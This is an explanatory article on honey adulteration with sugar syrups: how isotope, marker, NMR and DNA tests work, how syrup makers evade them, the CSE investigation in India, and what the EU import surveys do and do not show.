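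To allow for measurement error, the JRC widened the limits in its 2023 survey to ±1.33‰ for the difference between fructose and glucose, and to between ±2.49‰ and ±2.68‰ for the other comparisons. The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) has since standardised the measurement in *Food authenticity* (2024), but the document includes no criteria for which results should fail.

### Why a C3 syrup can pass both tests

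LC-IRMS detects C3 syrup only when the syrup's isotope ratios differ enough from the honey's or from each other. If the honey is again at −25.0‰ and every sugar in the rice syrup is at −26.5‰, replacing half the honey moves both fructose and glucose to −25.75‰. The difference between them is still zero, and each is only 0.75‰ from the protein. Even if 95% of the jar were rice syrup, the sugars would be about 1.4‰ from the protein, well inside the 2.1‰ limit. The syrup can pass without matching the honey exactly because the limits must allow for natural variation.

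According to the JRC's reports, LC-IRMS detects C3 syrups at levels above 10%, but this figure comes from a 2006 study and depends on the syrup. Elflein and Raezke identified a honey with about 11% rice syrup. The carbon isotope values of its fructose and trisaccharides differed by 3.1‰, and it contained longer sugar chains that they did not find in authentic honeys. A syrup without those chains and with more uniform isotope values could pass undetected at a much higher concentration. According to the Knowledge Centre's page, updated in April 2026, syrups that match honey's isotopic composition are already on the market, and isotope measurements can't detect them.

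### What the older test finds now

By 2008, C4 syrup in honey had fallen to a low and steady level while C3 syrup was increasing, according to Elflein and Raezke, who worked in a commercial laboratory. They ran both tests on 684 honeys that had already raised suspicion. The protein-based test found adulteration in 3%, and LC-IRMS in 34%. Awram says rice syrup is also cheaper than maize syrup, and that sellers cite passing the official test as evidence that they have done nothing wrong.

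In some places, sellers still adulterate honey with maize or cane syrup. *Stable carbon isotope ratio analysis of Philippine honeys* reports C4 sugars in 64 of 74 local brands bought online and 12 of 16 local brands from shops, but in none of 41 imported brands. Most of the adulterated products were more than three-quarters C4 sugar. The protein-based test can still expose crude fraud where sellers don't expect anyone to use it.

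European importers expect the older isotope test, which detects C4 syrups such as maize and cane. Between October 2021 and February 2022, authorities sampled 320 consignments of honey entering Europe, and the JRC judged 46% of them suspicious using LC-IRMS and tests for substances found in syrup. Ždiniaková and colleagues report that the older test "was not effective" in detecting the suspicious honey. They concluded that sellers had switched from maize and cane syrup, mostly to rice, wheat or beet. They don't give the older test's individual results, and its 7% limit would miss small amounts of C4 syrup. Still, dropping the test could make maize syrup worth using again, much as urea returned to wheat after concern faded.

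## How have syrup makers answered each new honey test?

Makers of syrup for honey fraud have made it from different plants, removed the traces that laboratories look for, and advertised it as able to pass specific tests. The Centre for Science and Environment (CSE), a non-profit in New Delhi, describes the most direct check of such claims in *Food Fraud* (2020). CSE obtained syrup samples from sellers, mixed them into honey and sent the mixtures to a laboratory. Honeys with 25% and 50% syrup passed. There is less evidence that syrups can pass nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), a newer test that compares a honey's chemical profile with those of genuine honeys.

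### From maize to rice and beet

By 2008, 17 years after the protein-based isotope test became official, C3 syrups such as rice syrup were replacing maize and cane syrups. Chromatography Today's *Tackling the Fraudsters*, an article from the maker of an NMR honey test, reports that the isotope test caught only 23.9% of the samples that NMR identified as adulterated. This figure assumes that the NMR results are correct, so the true one is higher if NMR wrongly rejected some genuine honeys.

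The timing suggests that sellers were responding to the test, but doesn't prove it, because rice syrup can also be cheaper than maize syrup. Later changes are stronger evidence because they involve removing substances that matter only in laboratory tests.

### Traces of manufacture

Rice syrup and honey contain the same main sugars in similar isotope ratios, so laboratories began looking for by-products of syrup production. Syrup makers use enzymes to break down starch, which consists of long chains of glucose units, and some fragments of these chains usually remain. In 2008 Morales, Corzo and Sanz published a way to find these fragments by chromatography. *LC-HRMS-Based Non-Targeted Metabolomics for the Assessment of Honey Adulteration with Sugar Syrups* reports a lowest detection limit of 1% syrup for that technique. In 2015 Du and colleagues published a method that looks for several markers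 in one run, and in 2016 Missler, Wiezorek and Beckh proposed the sugar mannose as another marker. Ždiniaková and colleagues tested honey entering the EU in 2021 and 2022 for all of these markers.

| Marker | Where it comes from | What it suggests | Why its absence can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starch fragments of six or more glucose units | Starch that enzymes did not fully break down | Syrup from maize, rice, wheat or other starch | Beet and cane syrups don't come from starch, and purification can remove the fragments |
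| Mannose | Side reactions that convert one simple sugar into another | Syrup, or honey treated with resin | Some syrups contain too little to detect |
| Difructose anhydride (DFA) | Pairs of fructose units that join during processing | High-fructose maize syrup, or syrup from beet or cane sugar | Rice syrup may contain none |
| 2-acetylfuran-3-glucopyranoside (AFGP) | Rice syrup | Rice syrup | Other syrups lack it, and makers can remove it |
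| Foreign enzymes | Enzymes left over from splitting starch or table sugar | Syrup made with those enzymes | The maker may have used another process, or destroyed or removed the enzymes |

Commercial laboratories often call AFGP the "specific marker for rice", or SMR. They also use a separate "trace marker for rice", or TMR.

A negative test for a marker provides little evidence about syrups that never contained it. *Honey authenticity*, which examines real laboratory reports, describes three honeys that tested negative for several foreign enzymes. The laboratory concluded only that it had no evidence of syrup made with those enzymes. A buyer could not conclude from this that the honeys contained no syrup.

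Positive results also need careful interpretation. The same three honeys contained up to 0.1 grams of mannose per 100 grams, and *Honey authenticity* notes that mannose is known to occur in honey. Ždiniaková and colleagues counted mannose as suspicious only when NMR confirmed it. A marker can also come from syrup that beekeepers sometimes feed bees to keep them alive through the winter. The European Commission's *Questions and answers surrounding Honey adulteration* (2023) warns that feed left in the combs will contaminate the next harvest. Such honey breaks EU rules even if nobody intended fraud.

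Testing for several markers makes evasion harder, but less so than the number of markers suggests. Of the 147 suspicious consignments in the EU survey, 44% contained two to five markers. The other 56%, about 82 consignments, apparently contained only one, and would have passed if the supplier had removed it. *Tackling the Fraudsters* says syrup makers have already found ways to remove both rice markers. Its publisher has an interest in replacing marker tests, but official laboratories describe the same problem. Ulrich Busch of Bavaria's food safety office told a meeting in July 2026 that fraudsters adapt commercial syrups to the markers used in routine tests, according to the Max Rubner-Institut's *Bericht vom 7. NRZ-Authent Fachgespräch* (2026).

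Sellers can find out in advance which mixtures will pass. According to the consumer group foodwatch, the EU's anti-fraud office, OLAF, found that exporters, importers and blenders sometimes used accredited laboratories to adjust mixtures of honey and sugar before shipping them. A seller can have several mixtures tested and ship the cheapest one that passes, without understanding the chemistry. Heuvel (2026) describes the same finding in *Süßer Betrug* ("Sweet Fraud") and adds that, according to German laboratories, fraudsters get around a new method within three or four months. Heuvel, a German beekeeper who promotes a rival DNA test, gives no data for that figure.

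### Resin treatment and pollen

Resins trap some dissolved substances as a liquid flows past them. The fruit juice industry uses them, and one Chinese manufacturer sells a resin for honey that it says removes antibiotics, pesticides and hydroxymethylfurfural (HMF), a substance that builds up when honey is heated. *Physicochemical Composition of Local and Imported Honeys Associated with Quality Standards* says resin treatment can also remove or alter a honey's colour, flavour, aroma and pollen. It reports that the US Food and Drug Administration does not want the treated product labelled as honey.

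Resin treatment began as a way to pass a different test, for antibiotics. In 2002, importers found the antibiotic chloramphenicol in Chinese honey. According to a European Parliament resolution of March 2018, cited in Down To Earth's *The Honey Trap*, Chinese exporters solved the problem with resin filters instead of complying with the rules. If a resin removes all the antibiotic, the low reading is accurate and the customer is safer. But the reading no longer shows whether the beekeeper gave the bees the drug, and the honey loses much of its flavour.

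People in the honey trade also say that resin treatment makes syrup undetectable. *Down To Earth*, the magazine that carried CSE's full investigation, could not establish whether this is true. The treatment could plausibly remove starch fragments or rice markers, but it would not change the isotope ratios of the sugars. It may also leave a trace, since Missler and colleagues proposed mannose as a marker for both syrup and resin treatment.

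Pollen mainly shows where honey comes from, because each region has its own mix of plants. EU investigators found that some traders had removed pollen and forged documents to hide where the honey came from. Others add pollen. The Max Rubner-Institut's *NMR reference database for authenticity control of honey* describes both removing and adding pollen as ways of manipulating honey to suit the tests.

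India has used a minimum pollen count as a purity test, but has lowered the minimum. A 2017 draft required 50,000 grains per gram, the 2018 standard 25,000 and the 2020 standard 5,000. A former head of the National Bee Board said that the reduction legalised the sale of rice and maize syrup as honey. The government answered that the new figure reflected the pollen content of Indian honey and that scientists at two research institutes had recommended it.

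A honey with 25,000 pollen grains per gram would still meet the 2020 minimum if syrup replaced 80% of it. But pollen counts vary widely between flowers, so a high minimum would reject genuine honey from plants that produce little pollen. It also wouldn't stop a seller who adds pollen to syrup.

### How NMR profiling works

Hydrogen nuclei behave like tiny magnets. In a strong magnetic field, they absorb radio waves at frequencies that depend slightly on the surrounding atoms, so each compound in a honey solution produces its own pattern of peaks in the spectrum. The area of a peak shows how much of the compound is present. Recording a spectrum takes less than five minutes, according to *The Importance of Testing the Quality and Authenticity of Food Products*, but the equipment is very expensive.

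Laboratories can use the spectrum to measure named substances, as an official laboratory in Karlsruhe does for more than 25 compounds in honey. They can also compare the whole profile with those of genuine honeys, which makes NMR a non-targeted test. According to Bruker's *Corporate Social Responsibility*, the company's database contains 18,000 reference honeys from more than 50 countries. Laboratories disagree about how far to trust such databases.

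Passing a profile test is harder than removing one marker because the mixture has to look normal in many respects at once. A syrup with the wrong balance of sugars, or with a compound that honey lacks, can stand out. But most of these mixtures contain real honey, which supplies the amino acids, organic acids and other minor compounds. Replacing 20% of a honey with pure sugars lowers the concentration of each by 20%. In the three honeys from *Honey authenticity*, the amino acid alanine ranged from 16 to 68 milligrams per kilogram, so a 20% drop could easily go unnoticed. A syrup with the right balance of sugars and no foreign compounds could therefore pass at a low dose and fail at a high one.

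### Syrups advertised by the tests they pass

An undated abstract on FARNHub describes Chinese websites selling rice syrup at US$500 a tonne and promising it would pass the C4 test, which was then Australia's official test for imported honey. In 2020, *Down To Earth*'s reporters found similar offers on Alibaba and other trading sites, under names such as "Fructose Rice Syrup for Honey". Sellers claimed that their products passed the C3 and C4 isotope tests, the tests for both rice markers, and the test for starch fragments. Some claimed that their products also passed NMR testing. Heuvel mentions a syrup advertised as containing bee enzymes, which would help it pass if a laboratory measured honey's natural enzymes.

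CSE began investigating because beekeepers in northern India were losing money while honey sales boomed during the pandemic. The beekeepers said the price of their raw honey had fallen from 150 rupees a kilogram in 2014–15 to between 60 and 70. Posing as a honey trader, CSE asked two Chinese companies for 200 tonnes of syrup that would pass India's tests. Both offered it, at $710 to $950 a tonne, or 53 to 71 rupees a kilogram. One said most of its customers used 50% to 80% syrup in their honey. It sent samples labelled as paint pigment through Hong Kong.

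The syrup and raw honey therefore cost about the same. We would expect this if packers could freely replace honey with syrup, though honey prices can fall for other reasons. At those prices a packer would save little by buying the syrup, unless there wasn't enough raw honey at 60 to 70 rupees.

Reporters also visited a factory in Jaspur, in the state of Uttarakhand, that made syrups from rice. Its owner gave them a sample of what the trade calls "all pass" syrup, priced at 68 rupees a kilogram, and said the invoice for a bulk order would describe it as honey. The owner promised the syrup would pass every test except NMR.

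Trade records showed that Chinese companies advertising such syrups had sent India more than 11,000 tonnes of fructose syrup in four years. That is about 2,750 tonnes a year, or 2% to 4% of the country's honey production, depending on which official estimate is right. Confectioners and other manufacturers also use fructose syrup. These imports could therefore account for only a small part of the adulteration that CSE alleged.

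### Six mixtures and one laboratory

To check the sellers' claims, CSE's scientists made six mixtures from two honeys and three syrups. One honey came directly from a beekeeper in Rajasthan, and the other was a commercial brand that had passed the Indian tests. The scientists added Chinese or Indian syrup at 25% and 50%, and made one mixture with 75% Chinese syrup. They sent the mixtures, with the beekeeper's unmixed honey as a control, to the National Dairy Development Board's laboratory in Gujarat.

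All the mixtures with 25% and 50% syrup passed the C3 and C4 tests and the test for starch fragments, but the 75% mixture failed. CSE took this failure as a sign that the laboratory had run the tests properly and that the other mixtures passed because the tests could not detect the syrup.

This is good evidence that some commercial syrups can pass those tests, and it agrees with the isotope calculation that honey containing 50% rice syrup can pass. But six mixtures are too few to show how often the syrups pass or at what concentration between 50% and 75% they begin to fail. Only one laboratory tested the mixtures, and the investigators prepared the samples themselves. The branded honey may already have contained syrup, so the mixtures could have contained more syrup than CSE calculated.

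CSE went further and said the syrups could bypass India's 2020 honey standard. The standard also requires the SMR test, and India's food regulator pointed out that CSE had not ordered it for the mixtures. At least one of the syrups came from a factory that used rice, so the SMR test, which detects rice syrup, was the one most likely to catch it.

### Twenty-two honeys from shops

CSE also bought 13 brands of honey in shops. At the Gujarat laboratory, all the leading brands passed except Apis Himalaya, which failed on SMR and starch fragments. Three of five smaller brands failed the C4 test, two of them with 20% and 27% C4 sugar against a limit of 7%. Nine of the 13 brands therefore met the Indian standard.

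CSE then sent honey from the same batches to a specialist laboratory in Germany for NMR and the TMR test. It also sent more batches of Dabur and Saffola, two brands that advertised NMR testing, and retested five brands that had failed. Four of the five failed again. The German laboratory tested 22 samples in all, and the combined Indian and German results for these samples were as follows.

| Result | Samples |
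|---|---|
| Passed every test | 5 |
| Failed both NMR and TMR | 6 |
| Failed NMR in Germany and the C4 test in India | 2 |
| Failed only NMR | 8 |
| Passed NMR and TMR but failed the C4 test in India | 1 |

The five samples that passed every test were three from Saffola, one from Markfed Sohna and one of the two from Nature's Nectar. CSE described the other 17, or 77%, as adulterated. But eight of those 17 failed only NMR, so the finding depends heavily on whether the German laboratory could recognise genuine Indian honey. *Down To Earth* says only five samples passed NMR, but its list of results by brand implies a sixth, Societe Naturelle (the last row of the table).

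### What the brands and the regulator replied

The companies denied selling adulterated honey. ThePrint's *‘Chinese sugar’ found in Indian honey* reports that Dabur produced a German laboratory report showing that its honey had passed NMR, and said it regularly tested its honey on its own NMR equipment. All three Dabur samples had failed in CSE's tests. Differences between batches or laboratories could explain the contradiction. Patanjali's managing director called the investigation a plot to defame Indian honey and promote German technology. Emami, which makes Zandu honey, said that its product met the regulator's standards. CSE had also found that it did, but its complaint was that adulterated honey could meet them too.

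The Food Safety and Standards Authority of India replied on 3 December 2020, the day after CSE published its findings. FSSAI (2020) said NMR would be of limited use because India had no database of its honeys, and that the test was expensive and needed skilled staff. Its scientists considered the required isotope method at least as sensitive. The lack of a database is a serious problem for the eight samples that failed only NMR, since some may have been unusual but genuine honey. However, all the Saffola samples and the Markfed one passed, so the test did not simply reject Indian honey. Another government body, the Export Inspection Council, had required NMR testing since 1 August 2020 for honey bound for the United States.

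FSSAI also defended leaving TMR out of the standard, saying SMR was more sensitive and more specific to rice syrup. CSE's results don't fit that explanation well, because Patanjali and Hitkari honey passed SMR in India but samples from the same batches failed TMR in Germany. Either SMR missed rice syrup or TMR gave false positives.

By then India had changed its rules several times. A 2017 draft introduced isotope tests, both rice markers and a test for starch fragments. In October 2019, a year after the final standard, FSSAI removed the rice markers and the starch test without explaining why. In July 2020 it restored the starch test and one of the markers, SMR, but not the other, TMR. Neo's *Sticky situation* reports that after CSE's investigation, FSSAI commissioned a nationwide study and asked other agencies whether a reliable test for added fructose and glucose existed. FSSAI said it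 would amend the limits if the new data justified it. CSE's director general, Sunita Narain, complained that the regulator still had not told the public that syrups could pass its tests.

### Can syrups pass NMR?

Nobody tested CSE's mixtures by NMR, so the most relevant evidence comes from a 2025 experiment for the German television programme *Frontal*, which Heuvel helped to research. Honeys containing 10% to 20% syrup all passed the usual trade tests, and NMR failed to detect the syrup in a third of cases. According to Heuvel, the programme's reporters also found Chinese factories making syrup that passes NMR.

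NMR therefore detected the syrup in two-thirds of cases. Heuvel doesn't say how many samples there were, and the doses were well below the 50% to 80% that CSE's supplier described. At such low doses, a syrup may pass because there is too little of it to notice, even if its maker hasn't matched honey's profile. A better experiment would compare ordinary and specially made syrups at several doses, in laboratories that did not know which samples contained them. Heuvel also describes supermarket honeys that looked normal by NMR but failed the DNA test. This is evidence against NMR only if the disputed DNA test is right.

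Societe Naturelle's honey is independent evidence that NMR can miss adulteration, though it is only one sample. The Indian laboratory found added C4 sugar, which comes from maize or cane, and the German laboratory found nothing wrong. One of them was wrong, unless the batch was uneven. If the German laboratory was wrong, NMR missed sugar that the older and simpler test detected.

Official laboratories still use NMR, but alongside other methods. At the July 2026 meeting, researchers who had compared several methods said that NMR, infrared light and mass spectrometry all showed good potential for detecting syrup, especially in combination. Some sellers evidently still use syrups that NMR can detect. AGES's *Überprüfung der Authentizität von Honig* (2025) reports that official testers checked 52 honeys on the Austrian market and found that three were not pure honey. A survey like this can't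 show how many of the other 49 contained syrup that passed.

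## How much honey is adulterated, and how reliable are the newest tests?

Nobody has a reliable figure for how much honey contains added syrup. The two main EU surveys found that 14% of samples were suspicious in 2015–17 and 46% in 2021–22. But the surveys tested different kinds of honey with different methods, and a suspicious result does not prove adulteration. The newest tests, NMR profiling and DNA sequencing, can detect some syrups that older tests miss. But laboratories interpret the results using private collections of reference honeys, and in one retest two DNA methods gave contradictory results.

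### What the two surveys covered

For the first survey, authorities in the 28 countries then in the EU, along with Norway and Switzerland, sampled European and imported honey at several stages of the trade in June and July 2015. The European Commission's *Coordinated control plan to establish the prevalence of fraudulent practices* (2016) describes how national laboratories first checked taste, pollen, electrical conductivity and enzyme activity, and then the mix of sugars. Honey that passed these checks went on to isotope tests, according to the Knowledge Centre for Food Fraud and Quality's *Frequency of honey adulteration*. Maquet (2018), of the Commission's research centre, the JRC, reports that 127 of 893 samples were suspicious.

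| Origin on the label, 2015–17 | Samples | Suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| One EU country | 275 | 53 (19%) |
| Blend of EU honeys | 96 | 19 (20%) |
| Blend of EU and non-EU honeys | 426 | 40 (9%) |
| Blend of non-EU honeys | 30 | 3 (10%) |
| One non-EU country | 55 | 11 (20%) |
| Unknown | 11 | 1 (9%) |
| Total | 893 | 127 (14%) |

Honey labelled as entirely European was about twice as likely to be suspicious as blends containing imported honey. This may mean that some European producers add syrup, that sellers pass off imported honey as local, or that winter bee feed gets into the harvest.

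The second survey covered only imports. Authorities in 15 EU countries, Norway and Switzerland sampled 320 consignments, 84% of them at border posts. The European Commission says the sample was 15% of the consignments presented to import controls at the time.

| Exporting country, 2021–22 | Consignments | Suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| China | 89 | 66 (74%) |
| Turkey | 15 | 14 (93%) |
| United Kingdom | 10 | 10 (100%) |
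| 17 other countries | 206 | 57 (28%) |
| Total | 320 | 147 (46%) |

The British result is probably weak evidence about British beekeepers, because trade records suggest that UK companies had processed and re-exported honey from elsewhere. The overall rate also depends heavily on how much Chinese honey was in the sample, and would have been 35% without the Chinese consignments.

### Why 14% and 46% do not show a trend

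Much of the increase could come from the design of the surveys. The first included European honey and the second did not. The first survey's 14% also leaves out honey that failed earlier checks, so crude mixtures with an abnormal balance of sugars never reached the isotope stage. The Government Chemist's *GC team contributes to ongoing discussions on honey authenticity* reports that 38% of all 2,264 samples in the first survey failed authenticity criteria. That figure probably includes honeys with false claims about flowers or region, which the first survey also covered, while the second covered only syrup.

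The methods changed too. The 14% comes from isotope tests. In 2021–22 the JRC also looked for starch fragments and other markers of syrup, so it could have caught syrup that the 2015 tests would have missed. Starch fragments and mannose, a sugar found in some syrups, were the most common reasons for suspicion in the second survey. Ždiniaková and colleagues say that the better methods may explain the difference between the surveys.

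No later survey settles the question. Paiano, Breidbach and colleagues (2025) published the mass spectrometry results for the 2021–22 samples in *Detection of Honey Adulteration by Liquid Chromatography—High-Resolution Mass Spectrometry*. They told the journal's reviewers that they knew of no other study of similar size, and that results from smaller regional studies would not be comparable because laboratories had not harmonised their methods. They also said that confidentiality prevented them from releasing more data.

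Police operations continue to find honey fraud but cannot measure how common it is, because officers search where they expect to find it. Whitworth (2026), in *Opson results reveal horse meat, honey, and olive oil fraud*, reports that a Europol operation took almost 1,700 tons of substandard food of all kinds off the market. US authorities have concentrated on checking where honey comes from, to stop importers from avoiding anti-dumping duties on honey from certain countries. According to the *Joint Statement on Honey Adulteration* (2025) by the beekeeping and farming organisations Apimondia, BeeLife, EPBA and COPA-COGECA, US authorities have recently added NMR and sugar profiling to these checks.

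### What a suspicious result proves

In the second survey, the JRC called a sample suspicious if it failed any isotope comparison or contained any of several markers. Some of those markers now look less conclusive. In April 2026, the Knowledge Centre for Food Fraud and Quality, which the JRC runs, said there are indications that genuine honey can contain the starch-type fragments used in the survey. It also listed linden, eucalyptus, jujube and chestnut honeys as possible natural sources of mannose, another of the markers. The survey's rule had no threshold for mannose, but the Centre reports that experts have accepted one of 0.02 to 0.04 grams per 100 grams for most blossom honeys.

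The JRC also told the German beekeepers' federation that it had "some problems" with one of its methods, a form of chromatography that finds long starch fragments, and that it preferred mass spectrometry (Deutscher Imkerbund, *Fakten-Check DNA-Analysen für die Untersuchung von Honigen auf deren Echtheit*, 2025). The JRC said it had used the two methods to confirm each other. But according to its own report, the mass spectrometry was not sensitive enough to detect fragments of ten or more glucose units, so it could not confirm suspicions based only on those long fragments.

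The JRC laboratory's accreditation, an independent check of its competence to perform particular tests, also did not cover the survey methods. Ždiniaková and colleagues warned that authorities might have to retest a sample before taking legal action. National authorities investigated 44 companies and sanctioned only seven for adding sugar, although the European Commission elsewhere gives a total of nine sanctioned EU companies. The other companies may also have added sugar, because most authorities used official laboratory methods that are less able to detect sophisticated syrups. Searches of computers and phone records were more successful and showed that some exporters and importers had worked together to add syrup.

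Some beekeeping organisations nevertheless treat suspicion as proof. DBIB (2025), a German association of professional beekeepers, describes the 46% as the rate of adulteration. The European Beekeeping Association (2026) says that 63% of the honey exported from Brazil to the EU in 2021–22 broke EU rules. The survey included only 18 Brazilian consignments, and no whole number out of 18 gives 63%. Even if 11 were suspicious (61%), such a small sample would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 40% to 80%.

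### How much syrup was in the honey?

The survey could not determine how much syrup a jar contained because its tests recorded only whether a marker was present. Measuring the amount of a marker would help only if the laboratory also knew how much of it the original syrup contained. For example, a little crude syrup and a lot of purified syrup can leave the same number of starch fragments in a jar.

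The 46% is therefore a share of consignments, not of the honey's weight. If the consignments were equally large and every suspicious one contained 20% syrup, syrup would make up 9% of the total weight. At 60% syrup, it would make up 28%. The authorities also sampled only one production lot from each consignment, even if it contained several.

The survey also didn't directly measure adulteration across all the honey that Europeans eat. The European Beekeeping Association puts EU imports for 2024 at about 175,000 tonnes and consumption at 435,000. If 46% of those imports came in suspicious consignments, they would amount to about 80,000 tonnes, or a little under a fifth of consumption. The JRC warns against applying its results to other periods, so this calculation only illustrates how a share of imports differs from a share of the market. Honey produced in Europe could also contain syrup.

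### The cost of flagging honey on any one sign

Running many tests makes it more likely that a genuine honey will fail at least one. The isotope test compares the carbon of fructose, glucose, two other groups of sugars and the honey's protein. Five values give ten possible pairs, and the original limit for each pair was meant to accept 99.7% of genuine honeys. If the ten comparisons were independent, the chance of a genuine honey passing them all would be

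0.997¹⁰ = 0.970,

so the test would wrongly flag about 3% of genuine honeys.

However, the comparisons are not independent. A honey with unusual protein can fail all four comparisons involving protein at once, so the failures are concentrated in fewer honeys. The JRC's wider limits also let more genuine honeys pass. The isotope test therefore probably rejected fewer than 3% of genuine honeys, provided that imported honeys vary no more than the honeys used to set the limits.

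The JRC could also flag a honey for any of five other markers: short starch fragments, long starch fragments, mannose, and two more. It did not publish how often these markers wrongly flag genuine honey. If we assume, for illustration, that each wrongly flags 1% of genuine honeys, independently of the others, then together with the 3% from the isotopes they would wrongly flag almost 8%.

A stricter rule could require two markers. About 44% of the suspicious consignments had two or more, so this rule would flag about 65 of the 320, or 20%, instead of 46%. It would wrongly flag fewer honest producers, but it would also miss honey adulterated with a syrup purified well enough to leave only one marker.

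### How wrong accusations depend on the amount of fraud

For a given test, the share of flagged honeys that are genuine depends on how common fraud is. The following table shows the results of testing 1,000 honeys with a hypothetical test that detects 80% of adulterated honeys and wrongly flags 3% of genuine ones. The last column gives the share of flagged honeys that are genuine if the test wrongly flags 8% of genuine honeys instead.

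| Adulterated honeys | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Accusations that are wrong | The same with an 8% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 29 | 65% | 83% |
| 100 | 80 | 27 | 25% | 47% |
| 400 | 320 | 18 | 5% | 13% |

An inspector can be fairly confident in a positive result on imports from a trade route with a lot of fraud. But if only 2% of beekeepers selling their own honey add syrup, the same test may flag more honest beekeepers than dishonest ones. A second, independent test would help in both cases, but far more with the beekeepers.

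We can also use error rates to work back from the 46%. If the JRC's tests detected 80% of adulterated consignments and wrongly flagged 3% of genuine ones, the true share of adulterated consignments was

(0.46 − 0.03) / (0.80 − 0.03) = 56%.

If the tests wrongly flagged 20% of genuine honey instead, the estimated share of adulterated honey would fall to 43%. If they wrongly flagged only 3% but missed half the adulterated honey, it would rise to 91%. The survey's figure could be too high or too low, and nobody has measured the error rates well enough to say which.

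False alarms are unlikely to explain most of the Chinese results, though. The tests flagged 28% of the consignments from countries other than China, Turkey and the UK. Even if all of those flagged consignments were genuine honey, the same error rate would account for only about 25 of the 66 suspicious Chinese consignments. For false alarms to explain the rest, genuine Chinese honey would have to trigger the markers much more often than honey from elsewhere. This is possible for some types, such as honey from jujube, a fruit tree grown mainly in China, but it is hard to believe that it is true of three-quarters of the country's exports.

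### NMR and the private databases

An NMR profile is only as useful as the genuine honeys a laboratory compares it with. *Honey authenticity*, the 2022 review by Walker and colleagues, says isotope analysis is the only advanced technique that is generally accepted. People in the honey trade and laboratories still disagree about NMR and high-resolution mass spectrometry.

Honey is hard to test partly because it varies so much. In a 2026 trade article also called *Honey authenticity*, Walker points out that beekeepers manage their bees but cannot choose where the bees forage. Bee species, weather, beekeeping practice and processing after the harvest also affect the honey.

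The largest NMR database belongs to Bruker, a maker of NMR equipment. Apimondia, BeeLife, EPBA and COPA-COGECA say it holds more than 28,500 samples from over 50 countries, including 100 types of honey made mainly from one plant. Common honeys probably have hundreds of reference samples and rare ones only a few, so a beekeeper with an uncommon honey is at greater risk of a false accusation.

A producer who fails an NMR test often cannot check why. The Knowledge Centre calls these tests a "black box" because a statistical model is used to set how closely a sample must match the reference honeys. A UK government working group has tried to solve this without forcing companies to publish their data. Defra's *Framework for Interrogation of Honey Authenticity Databases* sets out how an outside reviewer could examine a database's coverage, its records about each sample and the validation of its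 methods, with safeguards for the owner.

Publishing everything would also help cheats, who already remove known markers from syrup. Apimondia and the other organisations want databases to stay closed, with a statistical service that any official or private laboratory can use. They would also keep some markers secret except in audits and court cases. This would make evasion harder, but an accused beekeeper would have to go to court or request an audit to learn what the test had found. Defra's approach seems more useful for NMR, because an independent reviewer can check for missing honey types without telling syrup makers how to imitate the rest.

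Fera's *Honey Authentication by LC-HRMS* offers a British mass spectrometry test for 19 substances, including several of the EU survey's markers, for about £508 a sample. That is a little over 1% of the value of a 20-tonne container of honey at the EU's average import price. A beekeeper selling only a few hundred kilograms would pay a much larger share, especially if they needed a second test to correct a wrong first result.

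### DNA tests of supermarket honey

Honey contains DNA from plants, bees and microbes, and syrup can contain traces of DNA from the crop it was made from. Two private laboratories offer tests for this DNA. Sinsoma, in Austria, reads selected stretches that differ between species, while Celvia, in Estonia, sequences the DNA more broadly. Both compare their results with reference data.

In October 2024, a group of European professional beekeepers announced that 80% of the honeys they bought in supermarkets had failed a DNA test. They had tested 29 jars and considered most of them adulterated or entirely fake, according to Espacio Apícola's *European beekeepers demand metagenomic DNA analysis in honey* (2024). DBIB used the EU survey to argue that laboratories should add DNA tests to the established methods, because fraudsters can now get around individual tests.

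The strongest criticism came from Deutscher Imkerbund, which also represents beekeepers and has campaigned against honey fraud. Its members would gain if authorities removed fake honey from shops, so it had little reason to defend cheap imports. It said Celvia's first analyses relied mainly on Estonian honeys and that the laboratory did not disclose the size of its database. A German supermarket honey might contain nectar from Mexico, Ukraine and China. A test based mostly on Estonian honey could wrongly flag such a blend as fake because it contains unfamiliar plants and microbes.

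Deutscher Imkerbund also described a case in a country it did not name. The media had reported that, according to DNA analysis, a large share of imported honey was adulterated, and retailers responded. In a retest, the two DNA methods contradicted each other and partly contradicted the first results, so at least some of the results must have been wrong. The federation gave no sample numbers, so we can't tell from this case how often this happens.

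DNA tests can also miss fraud. According to Deutscher Imkerbund, Celvia's head, Kaarel Krjutškov, has acknowledged that they may miss certain amounts of highly purified syrup. Purification can remove the crop's DNA, while the real honey in the mixture still supplies DNA from flowers and bees. DNA tests may therefore be least effective against professional fraudsters, the group they were meant to catch.

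Celvia and its supporters have begun to address the complaint about the database by collecting honeys from more countries. *Honey bulk DNA metagenomic analysis to identify honey biological composition* (2025) used 266 Estonian honeys and 103 foreign ones, so 72% of the samples still came from one small country. The study looked mainly at what the honey contained and at bee diseases, and did not test how accurately the method detects syrup.

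German authorities have not been able to check the supermarket results. The Max Rubner-Institut's *Projects of the NRZ-Authent concerning Honey Authenticity Control as of June 2025* (2025) says that the national authenticity centre met representatives of both laboratories but had no access to documents on the market samples shown in the media. A German expert group concluded in May 2025 that the methods had great potential but lacked the necessary validation data. The Federal Office for Consumer Protection and Food Safety advised laboratories to use them only alongside standardised methods.

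Pellegrin, Linsinger and Alvarellos (2026), writing for the JRC, call for comparisons with existing methods and for ring trials, in which several laboratories test identical samples. To settle the dispute, organisers would need to send the laboratories genuine honeys from many countries and the same honeys with known amounts of purified syrup added, without saying which are which. Until someone does this, the claim that 80% of supermarket honey is fake has little support.

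### Official methods by 2028

The EU amended its honey rules in 2024 through Directive 2024/1438. Labels on blends must now list each country of origin and its percentage, where "blend of EU and non-EU honeys" used to be enough. The new labels don't show whether a honey contains syrup.

The directive also requires the Commission to adopt official methods for detecting adulterated honey by 14 June 2028. The JRC's HarmHoney project is preparing them, and the European Commission's *Protection of the European honey market* (2026) reports that the project is comparing results between laboratories. The Commission expects results by the end of 2027. An expert group called the Honey Platform advises on the work. It first met in November 2024, according to the testing company Intertek. The group has discussed creating an EU reference laboratory for honey, but in February 2026 the Commission was still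 asking members what such a laboratory should do.

The European Beekeeping Association doubts that the timetable is realistic. It says that validating a method across the EU typically takes 15 to 30 laboratories, and that making it a legal standard and training staff would take at least two or three more years. If HarmHoney finishes at the end of 2027, inspectors might not have usable methods until 2030, even if the Commission publishes the rules on time. The association has campaigned for faster action and may be exaggerating the delay. The methods matter because, according to the association, current tests lack the necessary legal status, so border inspectors often identify suspicious honey but cannot refuse it, and national authorities then face the same problem in court.

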